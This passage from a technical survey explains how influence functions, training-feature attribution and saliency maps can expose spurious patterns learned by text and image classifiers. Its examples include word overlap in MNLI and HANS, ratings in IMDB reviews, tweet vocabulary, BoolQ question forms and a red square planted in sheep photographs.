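They then deleted one word from the test input and recalculated the influence scores. The most supportive word should have the largest effect on the prediction, so deleting it should change the list of influential examples the most. For sentiment, deleting that word left an average of 65.2% of the ten most influential examples on the list, compared with 75.6% after deleting the word that most opposed the prediction and 84.2% after deleting a word with a middling score. For inference, deleting the most opposing word changed the list more, leaving 33.0% of the examples,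 compared with 46.0% after deleting the most supportive word.

The difference makes sense given the two tasks. A word like "brilliant" usually means much the same in one film review as in another, so a positive training review containing it should support a positive prediction. In an inference pair, the word "manager" supports neither label by itself, because its importance depends on what the other sentence says about the manager. Deleting it can break a match between the sentences and change which training pairs are relevant, regardless of its saliency score.

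Han and colleagues suggest that influence functions may therefore suit inference better than saliency maps do. Their results are compatible with that, but disagreement between two methods doesn't show which one is wrong. As noted earlier, an accurate saliency map of a HANS pair could highlight every word without showing that the words matter because they match, which is a stronger reason to look beyond saliency here.

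### One prediction and its influential examples

The model correctly labelled one HANS pair "entailment": "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". Han and colleagues retrieved these training pairs for it, with two of the longer premises summarised here:

| Effect on the prediction | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | "Because you're having fun." | "Because you're having fun." | Entailment |
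| Supported | The president's mother, Lillian Carter, comments after a visit | "The president's mother visited." | Entailment |
| Supported | "Inverse price caps." | "Inward caps on price." | Entailment |
| Supported | "Do it now, think 'bout it later." | "Don't think about it now, just do it." | Entailment |
| Opposed | "H'm, yes, that might be, said John." | "Yes, that might be the case, said John." | Non-entailment |
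| Opposed | A coalition runs initiatives to raise awareness of personal finance and retirement planning | "Personal finance and retirement planning are initiatives aimed at raising public awareness." | Non-entailment |

The six pairs aren't about managers or secretaries, but in each one the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. The pairs about doing it now and about the coalition also reorder the shared phrases, as the test pair does. None of the six turns a passive sentence into an active one, which is the grammatical change needed to justify the answer. Han and colleagues concluded that the model might have relied on word overlap and reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

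A reader who already suspects overlap will find the table persuasive, but another reader might notice instead that several of the pairs are short, or that two of the premises include the word "said". Pezeshkpour and colleagues later tried to make the overlap easier to see by highlighting the important words in the retrieved examples.

### A curve that measures overlap

Reading six pairs also leaves out the other 9,994, so Han and colleagues devised a measure that uses the whole training set. For each training pair, let o be the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Let s be the pair's influence score for a particular test input, measured in standard deviations from the average score. The method fits the curve

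o = a + bs + cs²

to all the training pairs and reads off the coefficient c. If overlap is high among both the strongly supporting and the strongly opposing pairs, the curve is U-shaped and c is positive. A straight line could miss this because the two ends might cancel out. For an irrelevant pattern, c should be close to zero. A negative c means that the pattern is rarer among influential examples than among the rest.

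The coefficients look small because s can be large. With c = 0.0033, the squared term adds about 1 percentage point of overlap at two standard deviations from the average, but 33 points at ten standard deviations. The measure therefore depends heavily on the most extreme examples.

The average coefficient was 3.28 × 10⁻³ for HANS pairs that the model labelled "entailment" and 3.30 × 10⁻³ for those it labelled "non-entailment". Han and colleagues took this to mean that overlap still influenced the model when it chose "non-entailment", the label that overlap counts against. This is plausible, since another feature could have outweighed overlap.

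The numbers could also be nearly identical because much the same training pairs had extreme scores for every test input. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found signs of this problem in 2021 when they used training examples as test inputs and checked whether each one was among its own ten most influential examples. With ordinary influence scores on MNLI, this happened in 0.01% of cases, because a few training examples with very large gradients topped the list for any input. With gradient cosine, which ignores gradient size, it happened in 92.5% of cases.

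They also repeated the search for overlap on a much larger sample of HANS, using pairs that their model had wrongly labelled "entailment". The average overlap in the ten highest-ranked training pairs was:

| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 40% |
| Influence function | 44% |
| Gradient cosine | 56% |
| Similarity, Euclidean distance | 57% |
| Similarity in a ready-made sentence model | 41% |

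Ordinary influence scores barely beat random choice. The last two rows both rank pairs by Euclidean distance, but only the classifier's own representations put pairs with high overlap close to the HANS pairs. The ready-made model had not had the classifier's training, which suggests that this training made the representations reflect overlap. Even the best lists averaged only 57% overlap, which a reader could easily miss.

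These results weaken the case for ordinary influence scores more than the case for overlap. They don't directly contradict the U-shaped curves, because the curves also include strongly opposing pairs and Han and colleagues' scores were computed from more of the network. The coefficient also changed with the test input, which it would not do if the same outliers were the whole explanation.

### Natural sentences and negated ones

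For 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, the average coefficient was 0.65 × 10⁻³, about a fifth of the value for HANS. Han and colleagues concluded that the model relied less on overlap for natural sentences.

However, the two sets of pairs also differ in overlap, which is complete in all HANS pairs but usually not in ordinary ones. In the typical natural example shown, one person is "a draft dodger" and the hypothesis begins "They dodged the draft". Few of the words match, so overlap could hardly have caused a confident prediction of "entailment". The lower coefficient might mean only that the pattern was mostly missing from the test inputs. Natural pairs with complete overlap would have made a fairer comparison.

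*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested a BERT model on MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. The model correctly labelled 82.5% of the non-entailments in this set, but only 12.9% of those in HANS. So high overlap did not by itself make the model answer "entailment". Joshi and colleagues point out that many HANS pairs also require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice or the effect of "probably", so overlap can't explain all of the poor results on HANS.

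Han and colleagues next looked at what happens when two patterns point to different labels. They took the HANS pairs whose correct label was "entailment" and negated the hypothesis. For instance, "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor", which no longer follows from the premise. The average overlap coefficient fell from 3.05 × 10⁻³ to 0.53 × 10⁻³, while a coefficient for negation, calculated the same way, rose from −1.13 × 10⁻³ to +0.27 × 10⁻³. Training pairs with negation were uncommon among the most influential examples for the original sentences, but became slightly more common for the negated ones.

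Han and colleagues interpret this as competition between the two patterns. The experiment shows that the influential examples respond to the content of the test input, but it has two flaws as a test of reliance. First, negating the hypothesis changes the correct label, so even a model that understood the sentences perfectly should change its answer. Second, negation reduces the overlap. All five words of "The lawyers saw the professor" occur in the premise, but only four of the seven words in the negated version do. The overlap coefficient might have fallen partly for that reason, without any competition.

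### From common among the influential examples to used by the model

Han and colleagues called finding a pattern in the most influential examples a "necessary" but not "sufficient" condition for concluding that the model had exploited it.

The training pair that repeats "Because you're having fun" isn't sufficient evidence that the model counts shared words. Its two sentences have complete word overlap, but they also have the same meaning, grammar and length, so a model that compared meanings could learn from it just as well. Agreement between attribution methods wouldn't be sufficient either. When Schoenegger and Roth examined cases where different families of methods agreed, shared wording and the format of the prompts seemed to explain part of the agreement.

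Overlap is also partly a good reason for the label, which makes it harder to say what improper use would look like. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither would produce the label. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis makes the label neutral, as would most other replacements. So overlap has a high probability of necessity for entailment, but HANS shows that its probability of sufficiency is well below one.

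A perfect model would therefore still be sensitive to overlap. Sentences that reuse a premise's words are probably more likely to follow from it in ordinary language too, so overlap isn't a very good fit for the earlier definition of an artifact as a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended task. A model goes wrong when it treats overlap as enough to show that one sentence follows from another and ignores word order. High overlap among influential examples doesn't show whether the model is making this mistake or using overlap reasonably.

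The claim that the condition is necessary is also doubtful in practice. Pezeshkpour and colleagues assumed that the BERT model they studied mislabeled HANS pairs because of overlap, but ordinary influence scores retrieved pairs with little more overlap than random ones. If their assumption was right, anyone who took this result as evidence against overlap would probably have been wrong. A pattern might be missing from the top of the list because the scores are inaccurate, or because the model learned it from examples that show only part of it. For 14 of the 15 grammatical phenomena in Dai and colleagues' study, sentences that directly showed the phenomenon made up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. Most of the other influential sentences were related less directly, and they met some of the same structural conditions far more often than random sentences did.

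The models' mistakes on HANS are better evidence of reliance on word overlap than the list of influential examples, although they describe particular trained models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on HANS pairs that swapped subject and object it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Han and colleagues' coefficients might therefore have been different for another model trained the same way. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) provided more direct evidence in *UNMASK*, where they confirmed by editing inputs that BERT models trained on MNLI depend on both overlap and negation.

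### The pattern had to be guessed first

To fit the curve, someone has to write a formula for overlap. The method can then rank that pattern against others people think of, but it can't generate new ones. Han and colleagues chose overlap because earlier work on HANS had identified it, and they suggested testing a larger set of hypothesised patterns. They left the question of how users would interpret the influential examples for later. Their study therefore doesn't show that someone who had never heard of the overlap problem would have discovered it this way.

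A small follow-up suggests how much prior knowledge helps. In *HILDIF*, Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) used a BERT model trained on MNLI and retrieved ten influential training pairs for each of five MNLI inputs. One expert rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each pair shared the input's misleading pattern. The researchers then trained the model further on altered copies of the pairs, making more copies of the higher-rated ones.

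Before this, the model correctly classified 0.98% of the non-entailments in the lexical overlap part of HANS. When the researchers chose five inputs that contained the overlap or subsequence pattern, accuracy rose to 18.16%, while accuracy on the entailments fell from 99.56% to 93.99%. When they gave every retrieved pair the top rating instead of asking the expert, accuracy on the non-entailments reached only 2.94%, so most of the improvement depended on the expert's ratings. With five randomly chosen inputs, the expert's ratings raised accuracy only to 3.56%. Zylberajch and colleagues suggest that most of the pairs retrieved for random inputs were hard to compare, because they fitted several of the known patterns at once or none that mattered for the task.

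## Film ratings, tweets and yes/no questions: highlighting what made training texts influential

The influential sentence pairs that Han and colleagues retrieved were short, but readers still had to work out which words mattered. This is much harder with film reviews, which often exceed 200 words. Training-feature attribution (TFA) scores the words in a training example to show what made it influential.

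Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed TFA for text classifiers in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They tested it on two patterns that other researchers had already found, numerical ratings in film reviews and word overlap in sentence pairs. They then used it to look for unknown patterns in tweets and yes/no questions. All their classifiers were versions of BERT.

### Scoring the words of a training text

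An ordinary saliency map shows how much each word of the test input affects the model's score for a label. TFA shows how much each word of a training text affects that text's influence score.

In the influence score I(z, z′) = g′ᵀH⁻¹g, only the training example's gradient g depends on the training text x, as long as H and the model's parameters stay fixed. The gradient of the score with respect to x is therefore

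∇ₓI(z, z′) = g′ᵀH⁻¹∇ₓg,

where ∇ₓg describes how each entry of g changes as x changes. Koh and Liang had already derived this expression, apart from the sign, to estimate how a small change to a training input would alter the loss on a test input. They noted that it could help identify the features most responsible for a prediction, but they used it to alter training images so that the model would misclassify chosen test images.

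BERT represents each word by an embedding, so the gradient contains a list of numbers for each word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged each list to get one score per word. The score can be positive or negative, so a word can count for or against a text's influence, but large positive and negative entries in a list may cancel out.

A toy example shows which words get high scores. Suppose a text's representation has one entry for each vocabulary word, equal to 1 if the text contains the word and 0 otherwise, and the influence score is the cosine of the angle between two representations. If a test review and a training review each contain four different words and share only "4/10", the cosine is 1/4. Its derivative with respect to the training review's entry is about +0.19 for "4/10" and about −0.06 for each of the other three words, so the rating scores highest.

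BERT's representations combine all the words of a text, so a training word can score highly even when the test input doesn't contain it. If the model represents low ratings similarly, TFA might highlight "3/10" in a training review because the test review contains "4/10". Bacha and George later used this property with photographs.

The method also works with scores other than ordinary influence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found in 2021 that ordinary influence tends to favour the same few training examples for every test input. For TFA they chose two alternatives, both computed from BERT's last layer. The first was similarity, measured by the Euclidean distance between representations, and the second was relative influence, the cosine of the angle between H^(−1/2)g′ and H^(−1/2)g, which keeps the Hessian but removes the effect of gradient size. *RelatIF* (2020) introduced relative influence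 because ordinary influence functions tended to return unusual or misclassified examples that had little to do with the test input.

### From word scores to a suspected pattern

Pezeshkpour and colleagues present the results in three ways. One is a heat map, which shows the highest- and lowest-ranked training texts with their important words highlighted. It suits abstract patterns because a reader can see how the highlighted words relate to each other.

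To find granular patterns for a given test input, the method takes the top and bottom 10% (for example) of the training texts, picks the highest-scoring word in each text, and lists the words picked most often.

They also use a discriminator, a simple classifier that learns to tell the most influential texts from the least influential by the words they contain. It gives each word a weight, and words with large weights are typical of influential texts. The discriminator needs only the ranking of the texts, so it uses no gradient with respect to words.

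The full search has four steps:

1. Choose the test inputs, either from an ordinary held-out set or by building a small set of difficult ones.
2. Compute saliency maps for these inputs, retrieve their influential training texts, and score the words in those texts.
3. To find granular patterns, combine the word lists for all the test inputs and look for words that come up unusually often. To find abstract patterns, read the heat maps.
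4. Edit the test inputs to change the suspected pattern, and check whether the predictions change.

### Numerical ratings in film reviews

The IMDB dataset contains film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". Some reviewers include a score out of ten in their text. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a program that looks for small edits that change a classifier's prediction. In one enthusiastic review, changing "7/10" to "4/10" turned the prediction negative. Across 902 reviews in which the program had changed at most 5% of the words, ratings were among the words it removed and inserted most often relative to how common they were.

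Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 that contained ratings. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Replacing a rating r with 10 − r changed 34%, and giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed 38%. So the model relied on ratings, although most predictions didn't need one. The two higher figures also include reviews where the rest of the text was enough for the original prediction, but a contradictory rating outweighed it.

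Whether relying on ratings is a fault depends on the task. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count ratings as an artifact because they assume that the model should infer the reviewer's opinion from ordinary prose. But for someone who only wants to sort IMDB reviews, a rating is excellent evidence of that opinion.

They next checked how often each method would have revealed the pattern by looking for a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words for every test review. They ran a similar check for word overlap, described below.

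| Method | Film reviews: number in the top five words | Sentence pairs: top word occurs in both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Saliency map of test input, gradient | 64% | – |
| Saliency map of test input, integrated gradients | 78% | – |
| Relative influence, all words weighted equally | 0% | 32.0% |
| Relative influence + gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
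| Relative influence + discriminator | 48% | – |
| Similarity + gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity + discriminator | 99% | – |

(Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.)

The best combination found a number for 99% of the reviews, compared with 78% for the best saliency map. But the six combinations ranged from 48% to 99%, and someone looking for an unknown pattern couldn't tell in advance which to use. The best one pairs similarity with a discriminator, which finds the words that distinguish the training reviews most similar to the test review from the least similar. It uses neither an influence function nor a gradient with respect to words. Relative influence with the plain gradient was the best of the combinations that score individual words, at 98%.

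The comparison also gave TFA more data, since its word counts drew on the top and bottom 10% of the training set, about 1,000 reviews, while a saliency map covers one. Rare or irrelevant words that score highly in a single review drop out of a count that large. All 100 test reviews contained ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the lists would have looked different for reviews without them. If numbers had come up just as often for those reviews, the lists would still have revealed a pattern in the model, but they wouldn't have explained particular predictions.

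### Matching words in sentence pairs

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also examined the overlap pattern in natural language inference. They trained a classifier on 10,000 MNLI pairs, then retrieved training pairs to explain its wrong "entailment" predictions on HANS pairs. For each retrieved pair, they checked whether the highest-scoring word occurred in both sentences, which would point to overlap.

Similarity did much better than relative influence here. With integrated gradients, similarity put the top score on a matching word 80.9% of the time, compared with 39.5% for relative influence. Relative influence reached 32.0% with all words weighted equally, so highlighting added little to it.

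In the 2021 comparison, the two scores retrieved pairs with nearly the same average overlap, so they probably differ in this test because they highlight different words. Even so, the researchers used relative influence with the plain gradient, which had done very well on ratings, for the rest of their work. Similarity with the plain gradient did reasonably well on both patterns, however, and seems the safer choice when the kind of pattern is unknown.

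### Punctuation, "white" and "trash" in tweets

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Pezeshkpour and colleagues began their search for new patterns with this known bias, and wanted to know which words might contribute to such errors.

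Their data came from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), who collected tweets containing terms from a public list of hate speech and had at least three online workers classify each one. The workers classified about 76% of the 24,802 tweets as offensive, 5% as hate speech and 17% as neither. The list was imprecise, so the data also included harmless tweets containing words such as "bird" and "charlie".

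Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 of these tweets and explained its errors on 2,000 others. The influential tweets looked different for right and wrong predictions, but the researchers couldn't spot anything odd by reading them whole. They then listed the highest-scoring words across all the errors, leaving out words on the hate-speech list. Saliency maps of the test tweets gave the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". TFA gave "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

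To test these words, they replaced them with a blank marker and counted how many predictions changed:

| Masked word or symbol | Listed by | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| "white" | TFA | 33.3% |
| "you" | Both | 13.6% |
| "the" | Saliency | 12.7% |
| "is" | TFA | 12.5% |
| Full stop | Saliency | 12.1% |
| Colon | Saliency | 11.1% |
| "@" | Both | 10.5% |
| "!" | TFA | 7.6% |
| "&" | Saliency | 7.1% |
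| "trash" | TFA | 5.0% |
| A random word | – | 1.8% |

All ten items had more effect than a random word, so the model was sensitive to them. The two methods did about equally well apart from "white", which only TFA found. The other five items on the TFA list changed 9.8% of predictions on average, compared with 11.2% for the six on the saliency list.

The result for "white" isn't clear evidence of reliance on a spurious pattern, because masking the word can change a tweet's correct label as well as the prediction. For example, "white trash" is an insult, though neither word is offensive by itself. The paper also doesn't report how many tweets contained each word, so a third of the predictions could be a small number. Common words such as "the" may occur several times in a tweet, and masking every occurrence would disturb the tweet more than masking one random word.

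It's also unclear whether "@" and "you" are spurious. On Twitter, "@" comes before a username, and people often direct insults at someone, so both could be more common in offensive tweets generally. There is less reason to expect this of "&". It is difficult to judge which of these patterns would persist in ordinary tweets, because every tweet in this collection contains a listed term and most are offensive.

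Pezeshkpour and colleagues also didn't connect their findings to the original bias. They didn't compare how often the words occur in African American English and in other tweets. The masking results show that the model was sensitive to some surprising words and symbols, but not whether those caused the unequal treatment.

### Questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?"

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of about 16,000 yes/no questions from Google searches. Each comes with a Wikipedia passage that a model must use to answer the question. About 62% of the training answers are "yes".

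Pezeshkpour and colleagues read the most influential training examples for wrong answers and noticed that the questions often had the same form as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential example was a question about whether Thai basil is the same as sweet basil. Readers could see the shared form from the whole examples, without highlighted words. A saliency map of the test question would have been less useful because it shows no second question to compare with the first.

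To measure the pattern, they trained a discriminator for each test question containing the word "same" to separate the ten most influential training examples from the ten least influential. For half of these questions, "same" was among the ten words with the largest weights. This confirms that the influential examples shared a form, but a model can represent similar questions alike without using their form to choose an answer.

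They tested that by rewriting every question of the form "Is X the same as Y?" in two ways. The first, "Is X and Y the same?", keeps the meaning, so no predictions should have changed, but 10% did. The second, "Is X different from Y?", reverses the meaning, so all predictions should have changed, but only 23% did.

These results are evidence of two separate problems. The 10% measures reliance on form, because the wording changes while the correct answer stays the same. It suggests that this reliance was fairly weak, and some of the changed answers may have come from the awkward grammar of "Is X and Y the same?". The 23% measures whether the model responds to a change in meaning. The model mostly kept its answer when "the same as" became "different from", as though it were judging only whether the passage linked X and Y. A model that depended heavily on exact wording should have changed more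 of its answers.

Current models have similar trouble with reversed questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models' answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52%. These are open questions rather than yes/no ones, and the models are far larger than BERT, but ignoring a reversal is still a widespread weakness that may have little to do with how BoolQ phrases its questions.

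Clark and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that the dataset's questions and passages rarely include negation. A model trained on the dataset would get little practice at answering the opposite of a familiar question.

### Why the BoolQ pattern is not an artifact by the paper's own definition

Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition requires an artifact to correlate with the label in the training data. The form of a BoolQ question doesn't qualify because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, it doesn't correlate with either answer. Clark and colleagues' figures are roughly consistent with this. They put 29 of 200 sampled questions in a category that includes "Is X the same as Y?", and the answer to 16 of the 29 (55%) was "yes". That is close to the overall 62% given such a small sample, and "yes" would still be the best guess for these questions.

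A question's form could still matter in combination with something else. Suppose that, among questions asking whether two things are the same, passages containing "also known as" usually lead to "yes", while passages containing "a type of" usually lead to "no". The form alone wouldn't predict the answer, but it could affect which phrases in the passage a model relies on. The pattern would then be the combination of form and phrase, and it would fit the definition if it failed outside the dataset. Pezeshkpour and colleagues didn't look for such combinations, so the form of the question remains a clue to an unidentified pattern.

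The case does show an advantage of starting from a model's influential examples instead of counts of features and labels. Ravuru and Srivastava search for features whose presence changes the probability of a label, then test which ones the model relies on. That order makes sense for most shortcuts, but the search would miss a question form that doesn't predict the answer by itself.

### A study with nine people

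Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could find patterns using these explanations. They planted three kinds of pattern in IMDB reviews:

- They inserted one of six adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", into positive reviews.
- They replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common first names, such as Jacob or Emma.
- They kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, replacing the rest with "they", "them" and "their".

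These patterns predicted the labels in the training data but were unreliable in the test data. Nine graduate students who had worked with similar models took part. Each did three tasks, with a different explanation method and a different kind of pattern in each. In every task, the students saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and could type in new text to see what the model predicted. They then named the words they thought were most likely planted and the label those words went with.

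| Explanation | Planted words identified | Average queries to the model | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole influential reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Saliency map of the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

Whole reviews were almost useless here, and most participants gave up early. This is understandable, since one extra adjective in a long review looks ordinary. Highlighting helped a lot, but it's much less certain that highlighted training reviews are better than saliency maps. Each figure comes from nine attempts across three kinds of pattern, so one person's score can move an average by up to 11 percentage points. Two unusually high scorers could account for most of the gap between 31.6% and 47.0%.

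People using highlighted training reviews tried more inputs of their own, which makes the comparison harder to interpret because some of their success may have come from this experimenting. But a good explanation should arguably prompt people to test more ideas.

The participants also had information that a developer usually lacks. They knew the model had learned a misleading pattern, and the researchers had told them it involved the presence or absence of specific words. The study shows that highlighted words can help people search for a known type of pattern. Larger studies have since looked at whether people notice patterns without being told what to look for.

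### Finding suitable test inputs

TFA explains predictions for particular test inputs, so it can reveal a pattern only if those inputs trigger it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this the biggest caveat to their approach. In the ratings and overlap tests, they made sure every input contained the pattern, but someone who doesn't yet suspect a pattern can't select inputs that way.

With tweets and BoolQ, Pezeshkpour and colleagues started from ordinary held-out inputs that the model had got wrong. This requires no prior suspicion of a particular pattern, but the pattern must cause mistakes on some of the held-out data. The biased skin-lesion model made very few errors on held-out images with the same arrangement of patches as the training images, and those errors might have revealed nothing about the patches. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest having people build sets of difficult inputs interactively,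 which could help if they vary the inputs in enough ways.

### How far to trust the word scores

TFA also inherits the errors of the influence score. Strictly, a high score for a word means that changing the word in the training text and retraining would change the test prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues edited test inputs but didn't check this by editing training texts. Bacha and George later ran this kind of check on images.

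Influence methods have had mixed results in related work. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples. It also describes Infusion, a method that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples. Infusion changed models' behaviour reliably only on images, and its effects on language models faded with longer training. These language models are larger than a BERT classifier, but the results are a reason to treat highlighted words as suggestions until someone tests them by editing an input.

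Researchers have also extended word-level influence to language models. In these models, each word of a training text is both something to predict and context for predicting later words, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* separates a word's influence in the two roles.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take a sentence that a model generated and briefly train two copies of the model, one to make the sentence more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then compare the two copies' losses on each training passage. Because a passage's loss is an average over its words, the same comparison can score a single word or phrase.

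Berdoz and colleagues tested the ranking on a small model trained on books. One more training step on the top 20 passages changed the probability of the generated text by 471%, compared with 104% for 20 passages found by word search. On Wikipedia text, word search did slightly better with only the top passage. This difference makes sense if writing style spreads over many passages with different words, while one passage often states a fact in similar words.

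### Pooling saliency maps over a dataset

Saliency maps can also reveal patterns across many texts without using influence scores. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) compute a saliency map for every text in a dataset, keep the five highest-scoring words from each, and then group texts whose highest-scoring words are similar.

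Ebert and colleagues applied this to 2,500 IMDB reviews that a BERT model had labelled negative, dividing them into five groups. In one group, the most important terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". About 98% of its reviews contained a numerical rating, and it included half of the sample's reviews with ratings. Unlike in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test, nobody had to pick out the reviews with ratings beforehand. When Ebert and colleagues grouped the reviews by BERT's own representations instead, no group stood out in this way.

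The same approach found a template in a collection of comments by Wikipedia editors. Almost 1% of the training comments were automatic messages beginning "redirect talk:", all labelled "non-toxic", and the model had apparently learned to treat the phrase as strong evidence for that label. Counts of which words occur with which labels didn't show a link between either word and "non-toxic".

Ebert and colleagues also used pooled maps to retrieve training examples for individual mistakes. Their model had labelled the harmless comment "fine with me . ck" as toxic. The training comments with the most similar important words contained swear words that people had broken up with spaces or punctuation, leaving "ck" as a separate piece. The researchers judged that such neighbours explained 22 of 28 puzzling errors. Neighbours chosen by a simple count of words and labels explained 20, and the researchers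 say the difference may not be significant.

This method keeps the important words but discards their order and position, so it can't find patterns that depend on either. It could group reviews that mention a score out of ten, but it would treat "the lawyer thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the lawyer" alike if the same words were important in both.

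## A red square in sheep photographs: tracing a pattern absent from the test image

A classifier can err because a pattern is missing from the test input, as the skin-lesion model did on images without patches. A reader can't find the cause by inspecting that input, as they could with a misleading rating such as "4/10" in a review. Bacha and George planted a pattern of this kind in photographs and traced it by extending training-feature attribution (TFA) from words to pixels.

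Bacha and George fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, to tell sheep from cows. They had put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep and left the test photographs unaltered. The model came to rely on the square, so it frequently classified unmarked test sheep as cows. Bacha and George illustrate this case with pictures and give no accuracy figures for it.

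### Why Grad-CAM highlights the animal

Bacha and George first applied Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, to an image of a sheep that the model had classified as a cow. The map mostly highlighted the sheep.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from a network's feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers that record where in the image each learned visual feature occurs. The method has three steps:

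1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each map, which gives map k a single weight αₖ.
3. Multiply each feature map Aₖ by its weight, add up the results and replace negative totals with zero.

The heat map is therefore max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

In a photograph without a square, a feature map that responds only to red squares is close to zero everywhere. Its product with any weight is also close to zero, so the heat map can't mark the empty corner. Grad-CAM's third step would leave the square off a map for "cow" even if the photograph contained one, because a square counts against "cow" and so has a negative weight for that class. The map would show only what raised the "cow" score, which may well include the sheep's body.

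Hesse and colleagues produced the same effect in a two-layer network that sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel. Images in both classes had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, so those pixels carried no information about the class. The output for "no green pixel" still needed something to activate it, and the network learned a positive connection to red and blue pixels and a negative one to green pixels. On an image without green, an attribution map highlighted the red and blue pixels. These pixels had raised the score, but the map didn't show that the absence of green was what distinguished the class.

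A plain gradient map could in principle highlight the empty corner, because it shows how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values keeps any pixel with a value of zero off the map. But even without that multiplication, the map may miss the red square, because making a pixel slightly redder is very different from adding a whole square, and a feature with a large overall effect can have a tiny gradient at a particular image.

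Saliency maps may also contain traces of a pattern that is absent from the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) examined maps for images that had no planted artifact and came from classes the artifact didn't affect. The maps showed no obvious sign of bias that a person could use, but a separate classifier trained to tell biased models' maps from unbiased models' maps did so with very high certainty. This is little help to a developer who has one model and no others known to be biased or unbiased.

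### Drawing the map on a training photograph

Bacha and George next ranked the training photographs by S(x, z′), the cosine between the gradient g of a training image x and the gradient g′ of the test input z′. The most influential training photographs were sheep with red squares. To see which pixels mattered, Bacha and George took the gradient of the score with respect to the training image:

M(x, z′) = ∇ₓS(x, z′).

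The calculation that scored the words of a training text here scores each colour value of each pixel. For the misclassified sheep, a map of these scores for the top-ranked training photograph highlighted the red square much more than the animal.

With only two classes, computing the scores for the label "cow" instead of "sheep" only flips their signs, so the marked sheep photographs that support "sheep" also oppose "cow". They pushed the model towards "cow" only indirectly, because the model learned from them to recognise sheep by a square that the test photograph lacks.

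The ranking alone is weak evidence that the method can find a pattern, because Bacha and George had marked the training sheep as a group, so even a sheep picked at random would have shown a square. The pixel map is stronger evidence because it highlights the corner. However, Bacha and George compared a TFA map of a training photograph with a Grad-CAM map of the test photograph, which had no square. An ordinary saliency map of a marked training sheep would probably have highlighted the square too, as one did with the coloured patches on benign skin lesions. TFA's advantage is that it traces one puzzling prediction to a place in the training data.

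The same training photograph can also produce different maps for different test images. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the person was most influential for a test image labelled "person", and the dog for one labelled "dog". An ordinary saliency map of the training photograph does not depend on the test image.

Bacha and George also tried influence functions, but had the familiar problem of outliers at the top of the list. They show that, with very heavy damping, a form of relative influence ranks the training examples for a single test image in nearly the same order as gradient cosine. This form divides an example's influence by the size of the parameter change it causes.

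### Smoothing by adding noise

Raw pixel maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues found one possible reason by changing a photograph so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference. The network still classified every version correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps. Bacha and George apply it to the training image:

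M̄(x, z′) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓS(x + εᵢ, z′).

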